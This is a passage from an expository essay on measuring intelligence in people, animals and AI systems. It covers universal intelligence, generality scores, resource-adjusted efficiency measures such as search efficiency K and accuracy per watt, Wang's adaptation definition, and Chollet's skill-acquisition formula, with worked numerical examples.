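The more serious doubt is whether random programs are the right tasks. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and programs a related test in small environments whose parts were connected at random. People did no better than simple Q-learning, the method behind Q(0). Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very high on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

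An older objection is that no selection of tasks can reveal general intelligence because there is no such thing. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method beats another on average across all possible problems. Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of three bits, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Every method then gets 1.5 bits right on average. After two zeros, the next bit is as likely to be a one as a zero, so an agent that looks for patterns does no better than one that guesses.

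Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they do not use. If 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences 1/12 each, then after two zeros a third is three times as likely as a one, and an agent that expects patterns to continue has an advantage. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that some broader theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but they know of none.

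This answers the theorem, but it doesn't show that their weights are the right ones. If 001 and 110 were the likely sequences instead, the same agent would do worse than chance. The usual defence is that the real world has structure, so methods that exploit regularities do better in it. That is a reason to favour structured problems, but not short BF programs in particular. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. They chose a simple machine because such a world would be much harder to build.

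The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drops the requirement that the weights come from program length. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines pragmatic general intelligence as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and periods T

Here ν is the probability of each environment, and γ is now the weight of each goal in that environment rather than a discount factor. τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 if it doesn't, so an agent wouldn't lose points for failing to learn a language in a minute. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that period.

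Suppose a company sells 80% of its robots to homes, for tidying up, and 20% to hospitals, for fetching supplies. One robot scores 0.9 at tidying and 0.3 at fetching, for a weighted average of 0.78. Another scores 0.5 and 0.8, for an average of 0.56. If the sales shares were reversed, the averages would be 0.42 and 0.74, and the second robot would rank higher. The ranking depends on the weights, just as it depended on the reference machine, but the company can check these weights against its sales. Nobody has comparable figures for all the goals and environments in the world. A tester who wants to compare machines with people can instead choose tasks that cover known human abilities.

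Goertzel doesn't think any single number captures intelligence. He defines a measure of intelligence that accounts for the resources an agent uses, and a separate measure of intellectual breadth. Breadth is the entropy of the agent's success across contexts, so it rises as success is spread more evenly. An agent that uses the same resources everywhere and does equally well in four equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, while one that succeeds in only one of them has a breadth of zero. An agent that is equally bad at all four also gets 2 bits, because breadth is separate from skill. Breadth also depends on how one divides the contexts. For example, a robot that can only tidy would have greater breadth if every room of a house counted as a separate context.

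### Separating capability from generality

Sorting tasks by difficulty instead of by subject avoids this problem. An agent is then fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so a very simple assistant could be more general than a highly capable specialist.

The calculation starts with a curve that shows the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on the spread, which shows how far the successes are from filling up the easy end:

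spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the successes − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

The average counts every level of difficulty equally, regardless of how many tasks the test has at each level. Generality can also be rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Three agents with difficulties from 0 to 10 show how this works:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality | Rescaled |
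|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

A simple average would be the same for all three if the test had the same number of tasks at every level. Unlike the g factor, these scores also don't depend on who else takes the test, if the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

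Researchers have applied the two measures to people, animals and programs. When 496 people tried 23 mazes, their rescaled generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero because they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. Forty-eight people who took the C-Test averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well on the same test but were less general than most of the people, because they failed on easy sequences with other kinds of pattern.

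In another comparison, people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks from the 2010s had to match distorted pictures of objects to one of two originals. People scored highest on both capability and generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques were always right more than 60% of the time, but none of the networks were. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 72 they had already encountered. Most had a generality close to zero, because they did about equally well however many smells they had to remember. In one set of simple environments with rewards, programs were more general than people.

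Spearman hypothesized that general intelligence matters less among more able people. If this carried over to the new measures, more capable agents would be less general. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated in the maze test (0.03) and positively correlated among the people who took the C-Test (0.36). The correlation in the picture test was 0.92, but this is weak evidence because it came from only eight group averages over a narrow range of difficulty.

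The main weakness of the approach is that someone has to define difficulty. A comparison of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species measured a flower's difficulty in two ways: the share of the most similar flowers that belong to a different species, and the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify it. Under the first definition, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. Under the second, a linear classifier was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general. The first definition also gave a negative correlation between capability and generality, as Spearman's hypothesis would predict. The C-Test defines difficulty as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, so a different reference machine could change C-Test scores too.

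## Charging a system for the resources it uses

Suppose one program opens a safe with a million combinations by trying them all, and another works out the combination from the sound of the lock in ten tries. Both have about 20 bits of optimization power, even though the first may have made 100,000 times as many attempts. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008) pointed out that if a measure ignores time, resources and the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which can't miss the best possibility because it checks them all.

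With unlimited computing power, brute force would solve many problems that seem to require intelligence. A chess program could follow every line of play to the end and never make a mistake. Another program could prove any provable theorem by writing out all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations with almost no computation. It looks up the conversation so far in a giant table and gives the reply listed there. In principle, a table that lists an action for every possible history could copy any agent for a limited time. Nobody could build such a table, because covering every sequence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if it existed, it would score the same as the agent it copies on any test of behaviour,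 so telling them apart would require looking inside them or measuring the resources they use.

### For and against putting cost in the definition

Like Kurzweil, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro includes resource limits in his definition of intelligence, which he gives in a 2011 blog post as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources." His reason is that many tasks that call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

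Yudkowsky also wants to count hardware among the resources a system uses. In *Optimization* he recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should think of lines of code as spent rather than produced. Likewise, a system that needs twice the memory to get the same result is worse. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimization power by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though it made butterflies and engineers can't, because engineers use far less time and material than millions of species evolving across a whole planet.

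Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that including them is either unnecessary or wrong. If every possible system has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If some new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the immensely capable machines running on it were intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They don't mind if an agent is as inefficient as the lookup table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They treat efficiency as an important but separate goal for AI research.

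The claim that limits are superfluous is the weaker part of this argument, because knowing that every system has finite resources doesn't tell us which of two systems used more. The rat is a better example, since most people would probably agree with Legg and Hutter about it. But most people would also think less of a student who needs a week for a problem that a classmate solves in a minute. When people judge intelligence, they seem to take time and failed attempts into account, but not the amount of brain tissue used.

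Whether to count the resources a system uses also depends on the purpose of the measurement. Yudkowsky himself leaves them out when he discusses how much harm an AI could do. If a machine wiped out humanity, he argues, it would make no difference that somebody had called it "not really intelligent". An engineer choosing between two designs for the same job can't ignore resource use.

### Dividing by resources

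Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing optimization by resources used was naive, and gave a counterexample. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he compares a mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed. The ratio doesn't reflect this because bits are logarithmic. An 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit target, and the second mind hit it with only twice the work.

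Hanson had already objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. He proposed a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. A farm's production function, for example, gives the harvest for any combination of land, labour and fertiliser, and shows how much an extra unit of each would add. A mind's production function would give its performance on a particular task, and its intelligence would be one of the features that affect that performance.

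*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an archived blog post, applies this idea to computers with a standard formula called the Cobb–Douglas function:

intelligence = S^α × H^β

S is the quality of the software, H is the amount of hardware, and the exponents show how much each one matters. Suppose both exponents are 1/2, so the score is √S × √H. Software of quality 4 then scores 20 on 100 processors, or 0.2 per processor. On 400 processors the same software scores 40, or 0.1 per processor. Dividing by resources makes the software look half as good, but in the production function S is still 4 and only H has changed.

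The post uses the formula to work out how a system should split its effort between improving its software and earning more hardware. The model predicts that intelligence will grow exponentially if the exponents add up to 1, grow more slowly if they add up to less, and become infinite in a finite time if they add up to more.

Yudkowsky doubted that Hanson's approach was much of an improvement. The effect of adding one more unit of an input is also a ratio, of extra output to extra input. In the example it halves as well, from 0.1 per extra processor to 0.05. But this objection applies only to using one such rate by itself, since the whole function would still give the software a 4 on any number of processors. Finding the function is harder. Software quality has no natural unit, so someone would have to infer it by running many systems on different amounts of hardware.

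The resources a system uses also need a common unit. Processors are interchangeable, but Yudkowsky asks how to count the resources he uses when he draws on a thousand unique memories to write an essay. An economist might value resources at market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, which may get it wrong. It also makes it impossible to ask how smart a whole economy is, because a more capable economy might value the same resources very differently.

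A mind's own choices don't reveal the right weights for different resources either. Omohundro pointed out that a rational AI should divide its computing power so that it gains nothing by moving a little from one task to another. But an observer who is measuring how well a mind thinks can't assume that it is rational. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processor time, memory may be twice as useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

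Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. One system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. He ranks human engineers above natural selection because he is confident that, with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, they would produce far better designs than biology has. The minds with 40 and 80 bits stay unranked until someone finds out what each can do with the other's resources. Even then, neither may rank above the other overall, because the mind that does better with few resources may do worse with more. One commenter noted, for example, that a human mind with ten times as much memory might be overwhelmed.

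### Comparing a system with blind search

One can avoid some of these problems by comparing each system with a searcher that has no skill at all. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, do this so that they can put single cells, worms and brains on the same scale. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost to the agent)

K compares the average amount of a resource that blind search and the agent use over many searches. If blind search uses 10,000 joules of energy and the agent uses 10, K is 3. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means a tenfold reduction in the amount used. The resource can be energy, time or some other quantity, as long as it is the same for both searches.

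The comparison is fair only if the blind searcher faces the same problem as the agent, with the same goals, permitted moves and cost per move. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that unfairly handicapping the blind searcher makes the agent look more intelligent than it is. For example, a safe-cracker who forgets which combinations have failed needs a million tries on average, while one who keeps a list needs about half a million. Using the forgetful safe-cracker as the baseline instead of the other adds 0.3 to every agent's K.

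Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K for *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a trail of the chemical cyclic AMP to its food. It can cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in 100 seconds. Moving at random, it would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to drift that far. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as blind search, and its K is 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random motion halves the drifting time, which lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0. Both estimates of K are probably too low, since a cell that drifts ten lengths will usually end up somewhere other than at the food.

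Chis-Ciure and Levin get a far higher score for *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride in the water destroys the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. By day 37 they have new heads that tolerate it, in which about 2,700 genes are more or less active than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to change exactly the right ten of these genes, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, so it was about 10²¹ times as efficient as that search, which gives it a K of about 21.

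They call this a very conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumption of ten genes. With five genes the same calculation gives a K of about 9, and with twenty it gives about 44. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works, and if a billion did, K would drop from 21 to 12. The gap between the amoeba and the flatworm is therefore weak evidence that one is more intelligent than the other. The worm may also hardly search at all. If it has an inherited response to this kind of damage, evolution did most of the searching, and K doesn't count that search against the worm.

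Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K is additive, so that the K of a complex search is the sum of the Ks of its independent stages. This is true only if the reductions in search multiply. When one task follows another, the numbers of tries add up instead. Suppose each of two locks takes 100 blind tries or 10 skilled ones, for a K of 1. Opening both takes 200 blind tries or 20 skilled ones, so K is still 1 rather than 2. Staying the same is arguably an advantage over optimization power, which grows with every puzzle a machine solves.

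### From division to subtraction

K has a simple relationship to optimization power under one assumption, although neither Yudkowsky nor Chis-Ciure and Levin derive it in the works discussed here. Assume that blind search means drawing outcomes at random from the baseline, with each draw independent of the others and costing one unit. If an agent hits a target of b bits, a random draw hits it with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so blind search takes 2ᵇ draws on average. Dividing this by the agent's cost and taking the base-2 logarithm gives

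saving in bits = optimization power − log₂(agent's cost)

One point of K equals 3.32 bits of saving. If a draw costs the same as one computing operation, Yudkowsky's two minds score as follows:

| | Optimization power | Operations | Bits per trillion operations | Saving in bits | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mind | 40 bits | 1 trillion | 40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Second mind | 80 bits | 2 trillion | 40 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

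If each draw takes one operation, the first mind is barely better than guessing, because blind search would need 1.1 trillion draws to hit its 40-bit target and the mind used a trillion operations. For the second mind's target, blind search would need about 10²⁴ draws. If each draw takes a thousand operations, both minds gain about 10 bits, but the difference between them is still 39 bits.

Subtraction also gives exhaustive search a sensible score, since it saves almost nothing however small the target is. But subtraction barely penalizes extra work by an agent that is already far ahead. If the second mind had used a thousand times as many operations, it would still have saved 29 bits and easily beaten the first. Someone paying for each operation might prefer the first mind if a 40-bit result is good enough. The lookup table would do better than either, because finding an entry might count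 as one operation.

The assumption of independent draws doesn't suit every problem. An amoeba that drifts at random starts each movement where the last one ended, so its chance of reaching the food changes as it goes. One can still calculate K for such searches from the average resources used, but the size of the target alone isn't enough to determine it.

### Price and energy in current AI systems

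Counting operations is rarely practical for someone who uses a commercial AI system. The obvious cost is the price, which companies often set per token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. But a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make tasks cheaper. If the user can easily spot failures and keeps trying until the model succeeds, the average price is

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

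Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A completed task costs 4 cents on average. A new model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 40,000 tokens per attempt because it writes out a long chain of reasoning. Even if it succeeds 80% of the time, a completed task costs 10 cents on average, more than twice as much as before, despite the 80% drop in the price per token.

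The comparison may reverse on harder tasks. If the old model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the new one succeeds once in ten, each success costs $20 with the old model and 80 cents with the new one. So people who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper may both be right if one compares the price of tokens and the other compares the cost of completed tasks, or if they have different tasks in mind. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking the answers, which can be large when failures are hard to spot. Prices can also make a model look efficient when its owner is selling it at a loss.

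Energy is a more physical measure of cost. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divide a model's average accuracy by the average power, in watts, that its chip draws while answering. They tested more than twenty models, most of them small enough to run outside a data centre, on about a million chat prompts and exam-style questions. For chat prompts, an answer counted as accurate if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. The best combination of model and local chip improved 5.3-fold in two years:

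| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 watts |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 watts |

Most of the gain came from the models, which became 3.1 times as accurate, while power fell by a factor of 1.7. But watts measure the rate at which a chip uses energy, not the total. A chip that draws half the power but takes four times as long looks twice as good per watt, although it uses twice the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also calculate accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold. The chips contributed more to that improvement than the models did, because newer chips also finish sooner.

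Accuracy per watt has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's ratio. One of the exams, MMLU-Pro, offers ten answers to each question, so a program that guesses gets about 10% right. If it runs on a chip that draws one watt, its accuracy per watt is 0.1, about 24 times that of the best combination in the table. The measure is useful for comparing systems that are all accurate enough for the job, but it can't show whether a system is accurate enough.

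Accuracy per joule also depends on how and where a model runs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a specialised data-centre chip, the SambaNova SN40L, got 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max when running the same models. Processing 64 queries at once in a data centre gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as processing one at a time. The answers may be just as good in each case, so these differences reflect the hardware and the number of other users more than the model's intelligence.

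According to a principle proposed by the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, whatever chip is used. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) combines this limit with a definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and derives bounds on how much intelligence a system can produce with a given amount of power, in order to compare different kinds of physical system.

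### Costs that go uncounted

Even a careful energy measurement leaves a good deal out. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count only the power used by the chip, or the part of the chip, that does the AI computation, excluding the rest of the computer and any cooling. They note that software readings can be off by 10–15%.

Choosing the right model for a query also uses resources that may go uncounted. The local models together could handle 88.7% of the queries if each query went to the model that answered it best, but that requires knowing beforehand which model's answer will be best. In a simulation of 80.2 million queries in a day, perfect choices between small local models and a large one cut the cost by 74% compared with sending everything to the large model. A program that chose correctly 80% of the time cut it by 59%.

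Training is usually the largest omission. Price per task and energy per answer normally describe the use of an existing model, so including training means deciding how to divide the resources it used among the model's tasks. A model that cost $100 million to train adds one cent per query if it answers ten billion queries, but $100 per query if it answers only a million. The training cost per task therefore depends as much on how heavily the model is used as on how efficient it is.

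Similar resources go uncounted for people. A reader of *Optimization* wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but probably only a litter or a wooden bicycle on a desert island. The difference comes from tools and from knowledge that other people spent centuries acquiring. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes instead of individual optimizers.

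His alternative of dividing by the optimization that had already gone into a system would count such help against the system. It would also deal with the lookup table, which can answer with little computation only because someone has already worked out every entry. But it would require measuring what a system started with, including the knowledge its designers built in and the data it learned from.

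## Measuring adaptability by how efficiently a system learns

If someone plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that we can't infer this about a chess program. Its developers may have written most of its knowledge of the game into it, or trained it on millions of games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program as skilled at a task as they like, even if it can't learn anything else.

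Chollet uses this to explain the AI effect, the tendency of critics to say that a task didn't need intelligence after all once a machine can do it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this as moving the goalposts. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the researchers, and the program is only what they produced.

Psychologists draw a similar line between intelligence and achievement. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to reach a novel goal, achievement as what someone has attained in a particular field through instruction or practice, and expertise as mastery after a great deal of practice. To measure intelligence, they would give a person or a machine a task they have never seen before, with the same instructions for everyone and answers that experts agree on.

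Memory for digits shows why the task has to be new. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and the one who had reached 68 got to 106 after another 350 hours. But such practice doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a later study, training on digits didn't improve people's memory for letters, and training on digits they saw didn't improve their memory for digits they heard. A digit test is therefore a poor measure of intelligence in someone who has practised for it.

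Gignac and Szodorai apply the same reasoning to AI systems, whose training data often includes the content of the tests. In 2024 they concluded that these systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but found far less evidence of intelligence. This conclusion reflects the limits of the tests as much as those of the systems, because a system that has seen the questions might have been able to answer them anyway. It is also hard to tell whether a task is new, because nearly every situation resembles an earlier one in some ways and differs in others.

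### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang's definition centres on unfamiliar problems. He calls a system intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings even though its knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it faces. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can carry that procedure out. A calculator adding two numbers has both. Wang divides insufficiency into three conditions, which a hotel night porter also faces.

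The system must be finite, meaning its speed and memory stay roughly constant. Every real system is finite, but Wang argues that an intelligent one has to manage its resources instead of just using them up. The porter, for example, can't spend all night searching for one guest's lost umbrella.

The system must also work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, as when the phone rings while a guest is checking in. Each task has a deadline or at least some urgency, so a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.

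Finally, the system must be open to any task that arrives in a form it can take in. A guest may make a request the porter has never heard before, or tell him something that contradicts what he believes, and he still has to respond sensibly.

Wang argues that a system's knowledge and resources can be insufficient when it starts on a problem, even if the system later solves it. He adds that the conditions describe a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system may still have plenty of easy tasks.

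Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to allocate limited resources. It happens within the lifetime of a single system. The definition excludes evolution, in which changes arise regardless of experience and selection later keeps some of them. It also excludes instinct and ordinary software, such as a program that sorts a list the same way every time. Wang considers a fixed ability, however impressive, the opposite of intelligence.

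In Wang's view, intelligence has an advantage over a fixed ability when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to be useful. An instinct is usually simpler and more efficient if nothing changes, and neither will help if the changes are completely unpredictable.

Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation is too broad a concept, since it includes skin tanning in the sun and birds migrating with the seasons. Wang's exclusions already cover most of this, because skin doesn't predict anything from experience and migration is partly instinct. They also object that it can be unclear whether an adaptation has succeeded. For example, people often regard confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as adaptive, yet it frequently leads to bad decisions.

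Wang avoids this problem by counting the attempt instead of the result. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after a wet spring has adapted, even if the summer turns out dry and she loses money. But this makes adaptation hard to score, because a tester can see results more easily than attempts. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would better match how we use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. A tester can partly satisfy both sides by keeping the environment stable enough for experience to be useful, because a system that adapts should then improve.

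Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far, but qualifies the word "adaptation" because even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", in which the agent or someone else can freely add conditions that the adaptation has to meet, which isn't possible with natural selection. For example, you can ask a person to do the dishes without breaking any, or to finish before noon. People also set such conditions for themselves, like a teacher who decides to mark essays in the morning so that she can write in the afternoon.

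Thórisson thinks that agents handle such conditions by reasoning from what they have learned. If a shop claims that its rollerblades let people go through walls, a customer can dismiss the claim without trying them on, because he has never known a solid object to do that. Since Wang had already excluded evolution, the amendment may be most useful as a test, in which the tester adds a condition new to the system and sees whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

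*Types of intelligence*, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, builds on the same definition as Wang's article. It proposes calling the ability to solve particular problems "skill" or "expertise", and keeping "intelligence" for the general ability to acquire skills. The two usually occur together in people but not in computers. If we met aliens, they might be much better than us at some things and much worse at others, so the sensible test of their intelligence would be whether they could adapt to an environment that was new to them. But this test doesn't give a number for comparing two learners.

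### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula provides one by treating intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He separates the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the skill program that it produces. For example, a method for training neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. The system practises a task during a training phase, and then its skill program faces new situations from the same task without any further help. The score is

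intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every possible course of practice C, which Chollet calls a curriculum, that brings the system up to the required skill.

The scope is the set of tasks in the average, and the weight ω is the value the tester places on being able to do each one. Chollet thinks the scope should consist of tasks that matter to people, because even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short round trip through a few cities on a map, but when they have to find the longest trip, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale.

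Two systems' scores are comparable only if the systems have the same scope. If each score covered only what that system could learn, a system could lower its average by learning an extra task inefficiently.

θ is the skill threshold, the level at which the tester considers a task solved. Everyone being compared has to be able to reach it. The choice can change the ranking when learning curves cross, as they do in Chen's example of two students who change places once both know 90% of the material. With a threshold of 80%, the student who starts fast is the more efficient learner, but with a threshold of 95% it may be the other student.

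Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. In an example from Chollet, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program, "true if the number is above zero", fits both points but gets the next one wrong, because −0.1 is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

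Chollet calculates GD from the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the test. GD is the fraction of that program someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that did perfectly in practice and everything in the system at the start. If the whole program is 1,000 bits long and 300 bits are still missing, GD is 0.3. If the practice program already passes the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

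A system that always picks the simplest program that fits its data would therefore score zero. Universal intelligence, by contrast, rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. The two measures conflict less than this suggests, because AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, also retains more complex explanations and can switch to them later.

P stands for priors, the share of the 1,000 bits that the system supplies before it starts practising. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a lot about birds adds almost nothing to a system's priors for chess.

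E stands for experience. At each step of practice, Chollet measures how much of the missing part of the program an ideal learner could get from the new data, given what the system already knows. He adds these amounts up and divides by the length of the program. Repetition counts only if the system still needs it. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

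The last part is p(C), the probability of each course of practice. A course that doesn't bring the system up to the threshold adds nothing to the score, so a system that reaches the threshold half of the time scores about half as much as one that always does. Better teaching can also raise the score.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well. The shortest program that plays at this level is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest program that does perfectly in the practice games supplies 400 of those bits.

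One learner, a beginner, starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits, none of them among those 400. It has to get the other 900 from practice, and because it needs some repetition, its experience adds up to 1,100 bits. The other learner, a card player who already knows similar games, starts with 700 bits, including 200 of the 400, and gets the remaining 300 from practice without repetition.

The beginner therefore has priors of 0.1 and experience of 1.1, and the card player has priors of 0.7 and experience of 0.3. Generalization difficulty is 0.5 for the beginner, because 500 bits are in neither its initial state nor the practice program. For the card player it is only 0.1. If we ignored what each learner knew at the start, it would be 0.6 for both. With ω and θ set to 1, there are at least three ways to score them:

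| How the score treats priors | Beginner | Card player |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.00 |
| Adds them to experience | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.50 | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60 |
| Also subtracts them from the difficulty, as Chollet does | 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.42 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.10 |

The card player learns much more efficiently than the beginner if we count only practice, and slightly more efficiently if we also count priors. But in Chollet's formula, the beginner scores four times as much as the card player, because priors both increase the denominator and reduce the numerator.

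The numerator accounts for most of the difference here. A system that ends up with the whole 1,000-bit program must get every bit from its priors or its experience, unless it makes a lucky guess. Priors and experience must then add up to at least 1, and any excess comes from repetition. The total can be lower only if the system solves the task with some other program.

Chollet considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. If they are also given the same tasks and the same threshold, the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience on average to reach it. For comparisons with people, he would allow only the prior knowledge that humans seem to be born with. According to Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, this covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet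 designed the ARC tests around this list.

Even then, someone has to decide which inborn abilities count as priors. Chollet would not correct for inborn learning strategies, because he regards them as part of intelligence itself. But he concedes that the boundary is subjective, and that the brain's navigation system could be either knowledge of space or a specialised way of learning about it. The card player's head start might also come partly from good habits for learning games. If we don't count those habits as priors, the player's score goes up.

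### Objections to the formula

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that the formula depends on the programming language, much as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine. He imagines a task where 1 bit out of 100 is missing, so the generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, 1,000,001 bits out of 1,000,100 are missing, and the difficulty is almost 1.

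A language like that would be very strange, but a much smaller change also matters when programs are short. If the new language adds 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, the difficulty rises from 0.01 to 0.50. For a program of a million bits with 10,000 missing, the same change hardly matters. Researchers can also agree on a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle.

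Even if researchers agreed on a language, nobody could calculate the score exactly because, like universal intelligence, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Gurevich adds that no computer program can even estimate these lengths to within a fixed margin. He concludes that the mathematics is better as inspiration than as a foundation, and doesn't think Chollet's approach really needs it. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and test design, and says other definitions may be equally valid.

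Another objection is that experts score badly. A system that can already do a task has very high priors, and generalization difficulty is at most 1 minus the priors. With priors of 0.95, the difficulty is at most 0.05. Chollet intends this result, since he wants to measure learning and an expert has little left to learn. We can easily avoid the problem with human experts by testing them on something else, such as a chess champion on a task other than chess.

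A system that had already mastered every task in the scope would score close to zero, even if it had learned them all quickly and by itself. The tester could add new tasks, but scores from before and after the change would not be comparable. Alternatively, the tester could start measuring before the system became an expert, so that what it learned on the way counts as experience rather than priors.

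Choosing when to start measuring learning efficiency is a serious problem for large language models. Developers first pretrain these models to predict enormous amounts of text, and only later give them particular tasks. Pretraining counts as a huge amount of experience if the measurement starts before it, but gives the model huge priors if the measurement starts afterward.

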